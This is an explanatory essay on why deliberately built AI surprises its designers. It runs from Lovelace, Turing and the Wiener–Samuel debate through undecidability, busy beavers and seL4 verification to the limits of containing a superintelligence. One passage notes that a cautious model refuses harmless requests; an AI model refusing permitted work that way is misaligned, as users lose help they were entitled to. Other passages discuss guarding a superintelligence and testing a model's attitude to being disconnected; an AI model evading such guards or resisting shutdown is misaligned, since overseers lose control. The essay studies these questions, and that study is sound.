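# Why Deliberately Designed AI Still Behaves in Ways Its Designers Did Not Foresee

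## What the claim says and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter, answering a question, or writing a computer program. Engineers build these machines deliberately and can usually say what each one is for. Many people conclude that, unless it breaks down, such a machine will do what its builders intended and nothing else.

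The opposing claim is that deliberately created machine intelligence will still surprise its makers, so they have to do some of the thinking about its design before it exists. This claim combines a prediction with advice, and the prediction can be true even if the advice is poor. Many engineers, for example, expect surprises and propose to fix them as they appear.

The intuition has good grounds, because a computer carries out instructions that people wrote, or that came from a procedure people wrote, and a patient enough investigator can trace odd behavior to an instruction, the data or a faulty component. But that doesn't mean the people knew what their instructions would lead to. Someone who programs a pocket calculator with the rules of multiplication has, in a sense, put in the product of every pair of eight-digit numbers, but knows hardly any of those products.

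### Synthetic, and on purpose

The word "artificial" is ambiguous because it covers both fakes and real things that people made. The philosopher John Haugeland separated the two in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) by comparing them to gemstones. An imitation diamond is glass or another material shaped to look like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory, but it is a real diamond, with the same carbon lattice as a mined one. Synthetic intelligence, then, is real intelligence that people made. The term refers to the same thing as "artificial intelligence" without suggesting that it is fake.

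The comparison also suggests how a designed system could surprise its designers. A jeweller who orders synthetic diamonds for their sparkle also gets their hardness and very high thermal conductivity, wanted or not, because these properties come with the crystal lattice. If intelligence is similar, people who build real intelligence for one use will also get its other properties. Experiments are needed to find out whether intelligence is like this, because the analogy cannot show it.

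"On purpose" narrows the claim further by excluding intelligence that arises by accident, for example in a network of trading programs that nobody meant to be intelligent. Surprise would be trivial there, because nobody had a plan for how the network would behave. Behaviour should be easiest to foresee when a system is built deliberately, because there is a team with a purpose and a chance to test. This is also the only case in which there is someone to advise about forethought. The distinction is not sharp, since people may build a system on purpose and find in it an ability they never sought. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they used a largely experimental method.

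### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had planned but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing treated this as a leading objection to the idea that machines could think. The popular version of her claim is that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, but Turing pointed out in a footnote that she did not write "only". The physicist Douglas Hartree had argued in 1949 that her remark left open whether someone might one day build equipment that learns. Turing agreed that she had not ruled this out, though the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect it.

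Lovelace was right that the Engine's method comes from the person giving the orders. Her notes include a table of operations by which the Engine would have computed the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions with many uses in mathematics, and every step in the table is an order. But the reason to use such a table is to get numbers that person has not worked out, so her own example shows that someone can know how to order a computation without knowing its result.

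Turing thought a stronger version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, because he calculated too little or too hastily to know what to expect. He might assume, for example, that the voltage was the same in two places, then forget the assumption by the time the result came in. He thought the objection rested on a mistake to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at once. He expected the critic to answer that such surprises come from a creative act in the observer and do the machine no credit. Turing replied that this is equally true when a man or a book surprises us.

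Readers often take more from this reply than it establishes. Turing's surprises came from a lack of care, and he could have had fewer of them by working more carefully. He held that someone with the full table of a digital computer's states can predict what it will do, though he also defied anyone to predict, from its replies alone, what a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer would do.

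In his remarks on learning machines, Turing estimated that writing a program for an adult mind might take about sixty people fifty years. He proposed instead to write a simple program, a "child machine", and teach it. One method was to build the machine so that a punishment signal made whatever it had just done less likely to recur, and a reward signal made it more likely. He taught one such machine a few things, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noted that if a teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

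Turing wrote that people who teach a learning machine will often have little idea of what is happening inside it, even if they can partly predict its behaviour. Somebody programming an ordinary calculation, by contrast, aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Turing expected some readers to find it paradoxical that a machine's rules could change. He answered that the rules of learning stay fixed while lesser rules, valid only for a time, change under them, and he compared this to the United States Constitution. This counts directly against the intuition that designers can foresee how a machine they designed will behave. People put in the fixed rules, but the lesser rules come from the fixed rules and the lessons together, and nobody wrote them down beforehand.

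*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) stresses that Turing meant human fallibility to emerge in his machine as a by-product of learning from experience, not as a trick by its engineers. He reasoned that a learnt process cannot give a completely certain result, because a process that did could not be unlearnt.

### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later the argument had a working machine to argue about. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had begun in 1949 to write a program that plays checkers (draughts). *Learning to Play* (2026) explains how it worked. The program searched through the positions that it could reach from the current one, and because it could not search to the end of the game, it scored the positions along the way with an evaluation function. In its simplest form such a function adds up features of the board, each multiplied by a weight:

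score = w₁ × (pieces ahead) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (squares under control) + …

The programmer supplied the features, and the program adjusted their weights based on the results of its searches. Later versions also learned from professional games and from games against themselves. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, the program began beating its creator quite early on.

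Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, which makes them effective and possibly dangerous. He cited checkers programs that learn. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, they outplayed the person who had programmed them, using tactics he might not have foreseen at all and their own weighting of strategy. Wiener concluded that they escape from the "completely effective control of the man who has made them". He rejected the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody has put into it. He also rejected the reassurance people often took from that opinion, that a machine must always remain open to human interference and to a change of policy.

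A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener defined a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, has a criterion of good performance, and adjusts the rule to do better by that criterion. The definition does not require the designer to know what the adjusted rule will be. In the same book, he asked whether any creator can play a significant game against his own creature, and gave machines such as Samuel's as a case in which an inventor does.

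Wiener accepted that people may eventually understand the elements of any machine they make, but he worried that they might understand too late. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how, and by then criticism cannot prevent anything, just as a driver who reacts too slowly cannot avoid hitting a wall. Understanding must therefore keep pace with performance. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. An off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it, so Wiener demanded that people who start a fast and irrevocable process be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He had already made the point in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, where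 he wrote that a machine will do what we asked, even where we should have asked for something else.

The checkers program supports less of Wiener's argument than he wanted. It made moves its programmer had not expected, but it was playing to win, as he had asked, and he could still change its weights or switch it off. He failed to predict its moves, but calling that a loss of control is a stretch. Beating him was also no great feat, since *Learning to Play* rates the program at amateur level around the 1970s. None of this weakens Wiener's point about timing, which depends on the relative speeds of machines and people and would apply even to a program that played badly.

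Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, stated in advance, or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. Pessimists Archive's version of the "nothing comes out" sentence includes the phrase "Wiener to the contrary", which names the person Samuel was answering.

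Samuel was right that his program was not a genie and had no will. Its rules, its weights and the position on the board are enough to explain why it made a move. His reply is weakest where it says that the program's subsidiary intentions were "derived" from the programmer's. The weights that beat him did derive from rules he had specified, but he did not know them until the program had computed them. Calling something derived only identifies its origin, and rules can imply a result for years before anyone works it out. Wiener could have accepted nearly every sentence of the rebuttal and kept his argument, which was about what makers know and when they know it.

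Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also too narrow. Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly produces a false output. He noted that a machine that generalizes from particular cases must be expected to make mistakes occasionally. Most of the surprises in dispute are closer to errors of conclusion, because every component works as it should but nobody expected the result.

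Neither man persuaded the other. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and said the computer had contributed greatly to human progress. Two decades without the catastrophe are some evidence for Samuel's view, but they were a weak test. As Samuel remarked in the same comments, people had mainly used computers to store and process information, whereas Wiener's warning concerned machines that learn and that act too fast for anyone to intervene.

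The intuition persisted after the quarrel ended. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and its program. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* has since defended Lovelace's position under a heading made from her words. A contributor to Creative Computing (1977) wrote that it is wrong to conclude that a programmer can accurately predict his program's behaviour. Burck and this contributor can both be right, because a conclusion can follow logically from a program and its data before anyone has worked it out. Mathematicians, for example, were still discovering consequences of Euclid's axioms two thousand years after he wrote them down.

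### How developers make a language model

The checkers programmer at least chose the features his program weighed, but developers don't choose them for a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. The calculation takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a sentence, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

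The network's parameters start out random, and so does its output. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers gather an enormous quantity of text, including web pages, books and computer code. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next, and the training program records an error of −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is one in a thousand. Gradient descent, a standard method from calculus, then finds the small change to each parameter that would reduce the error. The training program makes all these changes at once and moves on to the next batch, repeating the process over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters a rule of grammar or a list of capital cities. But a network whose parameters somehow encode that Paris is the capital of France will predict many sentences better than one whose parameters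 do not, so training moves the parameters toward encoding it.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because questions often come in lists in its training data. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which people have written the kind of reply the developers want. Fine-tuning can use the same arithmetic as pretraining, applied to different data.

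The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is Turing's reward signal on a large scale. The model produces whole answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from running the code to see whether it passes its tests. A letter of condolence can't be tested this way, so developers often use a second network, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, to estimate which answer a person would prefer. In practice, developers mix and repeat these stages, and the process differs from company to company.

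The developers of such a system select the text, write or commission the examples, define the score, and decide on the size and layout of the network, but they do not set the parameters one by one. They can look up the value of any parameter, but can learn almost nothing from it alone about what the model will do. They largely have to observe generalisation, which is how behaviour from training carries over to situations that were not in it. Sometimes they observe a quirk, a stable tendency that nobody chose to put there, such as favouring one turn of phrase or agreeing with whoever is typing.

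### Merton's five sources

Purposeful acts had unintended results long before there were computers. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* reports that John Locke opposed a 1692 bill to cut the maximum rate of interest from 6 to 4 per cent because he expected lenders to get round it and borrowers to bear the cost. The same entry credits the American sociologist Robert K. Merton with the first full analysis of the subject, in a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. Merton began with the most obvious limit on foresight, "the existing state of knowledge", as quoted in Chopra's *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*, and then discussed others that have little to do with knowledge. The AI examples below apply his list to machines; some come from Wiener, and the rest are illustrations.

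| Merton's source | How it works | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | What people know is not enough to work out what will follow. | Developers cannot tell from a model's parameters how it will answer an unfamiliar question. |
| Error | People reason badly, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. | Checkers programs of Wiener's day carried one strategy through the whole game and were clumsy in the endgame, where it no longer fitted. |
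| Imperious immediacy of interest | Someone wants the intended result so badly that he does not look at the others. | In Wiener's illustration, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on bottles he cannot sell. |
| Basic values | Someone acts because a principle demands it, without weighing the results. | A laboratory that believes in openness publishes a model for anyone to copy and never asks who will retrain it, or for what. |
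| Public predictions | The forecast, once known, changes the conduct that it was about. | A company announces which messages its fraud filter will catch, and fraudsters reword theirs. |

Summaries of Merton's list vary a little; *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* counts complexity as an item beside ignorance. Merton was writing about people in society, but his list applies to AI with little adjustment because building and releasing a machine is something people do in society. The cases of the factory owner and the open laboratory suggest that better science will not fully solve the problem. Both could have foreseen the result with the knowledge they had, but they did not look, and a complete theory of neural networks would not have made them look.

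He used the word "unanticipated", which is narrower than "unintended". An unintended consequence is any result of a deliberate act that was not part of its purpose, whether or not someone foresaw it. If a developer makes a model cautious and releases it knowing that it will refuse some harmless requests, those refusals are unintended but anticipated.

### Actions, outcomes and tendencies

"Nobody foresaw it" can describe three different failures, because people can fail to predict an action, an outcome or a tendency. An action is a single step, such as the next move in a board game or the next sentence of a reply. An outcome is the end result, such as who wins. A tendency is how often a kind of behaviour occurs. For example, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses in a city will burn this year without knowing which ones.

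A person may be able to predict a machine's next action, its tendencies or the eventual outcome without being able to predict the others. After a checkers machine had trained for twenty hours, its programmer could not have named its next move with any confidence. He could have predicted that he would probably lose and, by Wiener's account, that the machine would tend to be awkward at finishing him off. In the bottle factory, anyone on the floor can tell that the next action will be to make another bottle, but the owner does not foresee the bankruptcy. Turing wrote that a teacher may not know what is happening inside a learning machine and still partly predict its behavior. He probably meant its tendencies, since that is how teachers usually know their pupils.

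How easy it is to defend the claim that machines surprise their makers depends on whether it is about actions or outcomes. For actions it is nearly a truism, since people seldom run a program when they already know every step it will take, and most of these surprises are welcome. Surprising outcomes are more serious, and the problem is often that the makers predicted only part of the outcome. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of a push-button war, trained on war games whose rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. Its makers could have correctly predicted that it would win on points, but their prediction would have left out the loss of everything else they cared about, including national survival.

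Tendencies present a different difficulty. A tester who holds a thousand conversations with a language model and finds three harmful replies can reasonably expect about three in the next thousand, but can't say which three. That expectation depends on the next thousand conversations being like the first, and once a company releases the model, its users decide what those conversations are.

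## Why knowing a program does not reveal its actions

Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its replies, and used it to argue against people who felt sure that no laws govern human behaviour. If observers could always find such laws where they exist, he reasoned, they could also work out a machine's laws by watching it for a reasonable time, say a thousand years, but his program suggested that they could not.

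Turing's challengers see only the program's replies. Someone who has the program can copy it to another computer, enter an untried number and read the answer two seconds later. This predicts the reply by running the program early, which works for a single input when the program replies quickly. But the builders of a hospital records system want to know that it will never erase the records, no matter what the staff enter or how long it runs. Running it early cannot establish that, because they cannot try every input or wait forever.

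### No checker works for every program

The halting problem is to determine, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved independently that no general procedure solves it. If a program H always got the answer right, someone could use it to write a second program, D. D takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H is wrong about D, so a program that always gets the answer right cannot exist.

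A perfect checker for "never erases the records" would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either. To find out whether some program T stops on an input I, write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T on I, with T cut off from the records.
2. Erase the records.

The new program erases the records if T stops, and never reaches that step if T runs for ever. The checker's result for the new program would therefore show whether T stops, for any T and any I.

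Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. His theorem concerns properties of what programs do, meaning the outputs they give for their inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's description. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but that safety depends on what a system does.

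Anyone who watches a program for long enough will see it erase the records if it ever does, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will, because it could always erase them at the next step.

### Ten entries and 47 million steps

These proofs use contrived programs. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game that tests whether short, simple programs are also hard to predict. It uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The machine reads one cell at a time and is in one of a few states. A table specifies what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The tape starts with a 0 in every cell. Among machines with a given number of states, the winner is the one that runs longest before stopping. (Radó also had a version in which the winner leaves the most 1s on the tape.) People call the winners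 busy beavers.

This is the whole of the five-state winner, which begins in state A:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
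| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

A reader can follow the first few steps by hand. The machine writes four 1s, turns back, and after six steps is in state E, where it would stop if the cell held a 0. The cell holds a 1, so the machine continues. It first reads a 0 in state E at step 47,176,870, and stops. That number is not apparent from the ten entries, and the only obvious way to find it is to run the machine, which a modern computer does easily.

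Proving that this machine is the winner was far harder. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989. The following year Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case (107 steps), predicted that nobody would ever prove it the best. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, mostly of people with no academic post, completed the proof in the spring of 2024. The proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, verified all of it.

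The collaborators could deal easily with the machines that stop, but they also had to show that the others never would. One of those runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. A computer that simulated a billion billion steps a second would need over 10²⁶ years to reach the loop, so the collaborators worked out the machine's behavior by reasoning about its table instead.

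That kind of reasoning has not yet settled every six-state machine. At the time of the paper, about 1,214 remained unresolved, including one called Antihydra. Antihydra's behaviour depends on a sequence that starts at 8. If a number *x* is even, the next is 3*x*/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3*x* − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The estimated chance of that is below one in 10 to the power of 224 million, so the machine almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody has proved it. There is also a 25-state machine that stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. Working out from the machine's table whether it stops would settle the conjecture.

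Knowing the value for any number of states would solve the halting problem for machines of that size, because one could run a machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never stop. So no algorithm can compute the value for every size. People have nevertheless found the first five values by writing many limited checkers, each of which works on one family of machines, and by proving the last 13 cases individually.

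### Programs that people write to be provable

The theorems rule out a single method that works on all programs, but proving something about a particular program may still be possible. Programmers can write a program so that such a proof will be possible, an advantage over busy beaver hunters, who must take their machines as they find them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make this the main point of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no procedure can check every AI system, and propose starting from components with proven properties and joining them only by operations that preserve those properties.

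The best-known large example of the approach is seL4, a microkernel. This is the small core of an operating system, which controls, among other things, which programs may use which parts of the memory. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, more than twenty for each line of C, and a proof assistant checked it. The team had designed the kernel with the proof in mind, giving up some ordinary features of C, such as the "goto" instruction, to keep the reasoning manageable.

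The proof guarantees that the kernel will not crash, will always finish handling a request, and will not let an attacker insert code by overfilling a buffer. Later proofs added that the kernel enforces its access rules, so a program without the right to change another's memory cannot do so. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code all work correctly. Researchers later dropped the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled code itself. These proofs do not cover attacks that infer a secret from how long an operation takes, or the quality of the applications. The kernel can keep a badly written program out of other programs' memory, but it does not correct the program's own faults. The kernel can also do something its users would hate, without contradicting any of the proofs, if the specification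 permits it.

Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so in principle one could prove claims about its behavior by checking every possible input. An input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 dots, that is about 10²³⁶ pictures, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Other methods avoid trying each input, and researchers have used them on smaller networks to prove, for instance, that no slight change in the brightness of a given picture will change the label the network gives it.

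AI designers lack a formal definition of "harmless". The rules for seL4 refer to things inside the computer, such as memory addresses and access rights, which a mathematician can define exactly, but harm happens to people outside it. Nobody has a formula for calculating how much harm a sentence will do. For example, the same sentence giving the lethal dose of a common drug is useful to a nurse but dangerous in the hands of a poisoner.

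Melo and colleagues assume that such a formula exists, and call it a judge function. It takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A judge function makes safe design simple, because a filter can replace every unacceptable output with an acceptable dummy. They recognise that the main difficulty is defining the judge. In their example, a network outputs its confidence that a picture contains a cat. An engineer can clip the output to guarantee a number between 0 and 1, as a probability should be. This proves that the output is a valid probability, but gives the engineer no new information about whether the picture contains a cat.

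The guarantee of stopping can also fail when developers run the network in a loop. A language model that produces one reply always stops, if only because developers cap the length. An agent is a program that calls the model again and again, acting on each reply, and it may never stop. A judge that inspects single replies also does not assess their combined effects. Melo and colleagues propose capping the number of rounds, which restores the guarantee but prevents the agent from doing longer jobs.

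Gumbau Mezquita disputes that making everything finite solves the problem. He accepts that one can in principle check a single fixed system, but an AI that rewrites its own code becomes a different system, and nobody knows in advance which one. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a certified property will survive the next rewrite. He describes this as Rice's theorem applied one level up, so developers can avoid it in the same way, by forbidding every rewrite that doesn't come with its own proof. He is right that this sacrifices generality, though engineers often make such sacrifices. His result matters more for systems whose developers let them change freely after release, because a certificate for one version does not cover the next.

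### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used computability theory to argue that no one could keep it from doing harm. They assume favorable conditions for the engineers, including a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. They count a machine as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which determines whether program *R* will harm humans when the state of the world is *D*. They then repeat the two-instruction argument, replacing "erase the records" with "harm humans", and conclude that nobody can compute Harm for every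 *R* and *D*.

The theorem is correct, but as *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes, it holds only for arbitrary programs, whereas people guarding a superintelligence would be worried about one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input. They conclude that asking what it will do includes asking the same about every program. This is the weakest step in their argument. A laptop can also run any program, including one that wipes its disk, but that doesn't mean it will. The question would cover every program only if the superintelligence carried out whatever instructions it found in its input, including harmful ones, and being able to simulate them does not imply that it would.

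Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that a guard must stop every harmful act and allow every harmless one, and their theorem rules out only a guard that does both perfectly. It doesn't rule out a guard that blocks whatever it cannot show to be harmless, or one that blocks everything. Either guard would make the machine less useful, and the group has a good argument that the loss would be large. People would want such a machine for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and the group doubts that a program restricted enough for formal verification could handle them. But that is a practical argument, and it needs evidence about how much usefulness each restriction would remove, which computability theory can't provide.

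Practical questions also have time limits, such as whether a given program will cause harm within the next hour from a given starting point. A large enough simulation could in principle answer that question, but it would need the state of the world as its input and might take longer than the hour. Melo and colleagues add that exhaustively checking one finite computer requires a much bigger one, which then needs checking too. These obstacles are an enormous version of Turing's complaint that he did not do enough calculation, and they would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

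Alfonseca and colleagues supported their case with busy beavers. About 40 five-state machines were then unresolved, and they thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than such small machines. A collaboration has since resolved all of them, but the six-state cases suggest that the assumption was sound. Alfonseca's team also acknowledges that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees. Nobody has proved, for example, that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches missiles. The team asks whether this everyday confidence would carry over to a machine that keeps learning, and concedes that computability theory cannot answer this question.

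### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

An outcome can be easier to predict than the steps towards it, even where no skill is involved. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The exact course of some automata can only be found by running them step by step. For some of these, Israeli and Goldenfeld built coarser versions that reproduce the large-scale behaviour without the details. Skill can also make an outcome easier to predict than the steps, but for a different reason.

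The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge remarked that writers have trouble imagining an intelligence greater than their own. A novelist can say that a character has a brilliant plan, but still has to come up with the plan. The idea now called Vinge's principle is that a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. People who design a system more capable than themselves therefore have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do.

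Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that this kind of surprise is quite unlike that of a random number generator. An observer who cannot predict a skilled agent's next action can often predict the result. A club player who faces a grandmaster knows that he is going to lose, even though he does not know which moves the grandmaster will make. If he could work out those moves for every position, he could play them himself and would be a grandmaster too.

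The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess makes this exact. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and 400 points gives about 0.91. For 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and 1/1.01 is about 0.99. The formula contains no information about openings, styles or plans. Ratings come only from the results of earlier games, so somebody who has never learned how the knight moves can make the forecast.

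The forecast of the result also gets better as the gap in skill grows, while the moves tend to get harder to guess. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. That may be roughly right for actions, but it is backwards for results, at least in chess, because the outcome is least certain when the players are equal.

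Forecasting the winner is easier in chess than in most settings, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, the rules stay fixed, and ratings can be estimated from millions of past games. Even so, players 800 points apart seldom meet, so forecasts for such mismatches have been tested less than forecasts for closely matched players. A machine that manages a company or runs a laboratory has no such record at first, and a forecast that it will "win" is of little use if its makers stated the goal wrongly.

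### Whether it takes equal intelligence to predict an agent

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so this is impossible.

It is hard to deny that someone who can predict a program's decisions is as smart as the program, provided they can do it in *every* situation and by thought alone. Someone who could work out in their head what the best chess program would play in any position could win games by playing those moves, and we would have to call them as good as the program.

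If we drop the first condition, the conclusion no longer follows. A beginner can often correctly predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, without having become a stronger player. Yampolskiy claims that nobody can predict the actions "precisely and consistently", and he adds that statistical prediction better than chance remains possible. So the proof allows for any amount of partial prediction, whether people could foresee one decision in a hundred or ninety-nine.

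The second condition fails whenever people have a copy of the system. Someone who cannot play chess can predict a chess program's move, without becoming any smarter, by giving the same position to a second copy with the same settings, provided that the program makes no random choices. The person and the copy together are as smart as the program, but the definition compares the superintelligence with people on their own. In practice, the bigger obstacles to predicting a system that acts in the world are giving the copy the same inputs in advance and understanding its answer.

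The proof also assumes that the gap in intelligence is what makes an agent unpredictable, which is only partly true. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, that a system less competent overall than a human could still have unpredictable strategies if it searched parts of a problem that people find hard to handle. Predictability also depends on the subject matter. No agent, however intelligent, can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, because the game has too few positions to allow a surprising strategy. Chemistry leaves some room for surprise, but even a very intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, so an agent might use facts that people don't know and win by a method they would not have expected to work even if they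 had seen it beforehand.

It is possible to prove a limit on what a system does without predicting what it does within that limit. Nobody can predict the moves of the strongest chess programs, but a programmer can make a program choose only from a list of legal moves and so prove that every move will be legal. Similarly, the seL4 team cannot predict which program will ask for memory next, but they can guarantee that the kernel will refuse an improper request. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still aim for safer AI. That impossibility doesn't follow from unpredictable actions alone, but complete safety may be impossible for another reason, such as the lack of any formal statement of harm.

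### Unpredictable because of noise

A system can also be hard to predict because it is erratic. A skilled player may win every game by a different route, whereas a player who moves at random is unpredictable and doesn't reliably win. Language models have some of this randomness because a computer usually picks each token by a weighted draw. A developer who asks a model the same question twice may get two different answers, and only one may be right.

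Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of the error that models make is erratic and how much is consistent. They used a standard piece of statistics, which splits the average squared error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by error the "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the system makes the same mistake every time and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and a model answers four times:

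| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 100, 120, 100, 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |

They tested models that reason at length before answering: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. All date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being disconnected. They generally took at least 30 samples for each question. For multiple choice, they used a version of the same formula that works on probabilities, and for software, they recorded which automatic tests each repair passed.

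On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because harder questions require longer reasoning and also produce more scattered mistakes. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although they were right about as often.

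Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and on easy questions their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was quite noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

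Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

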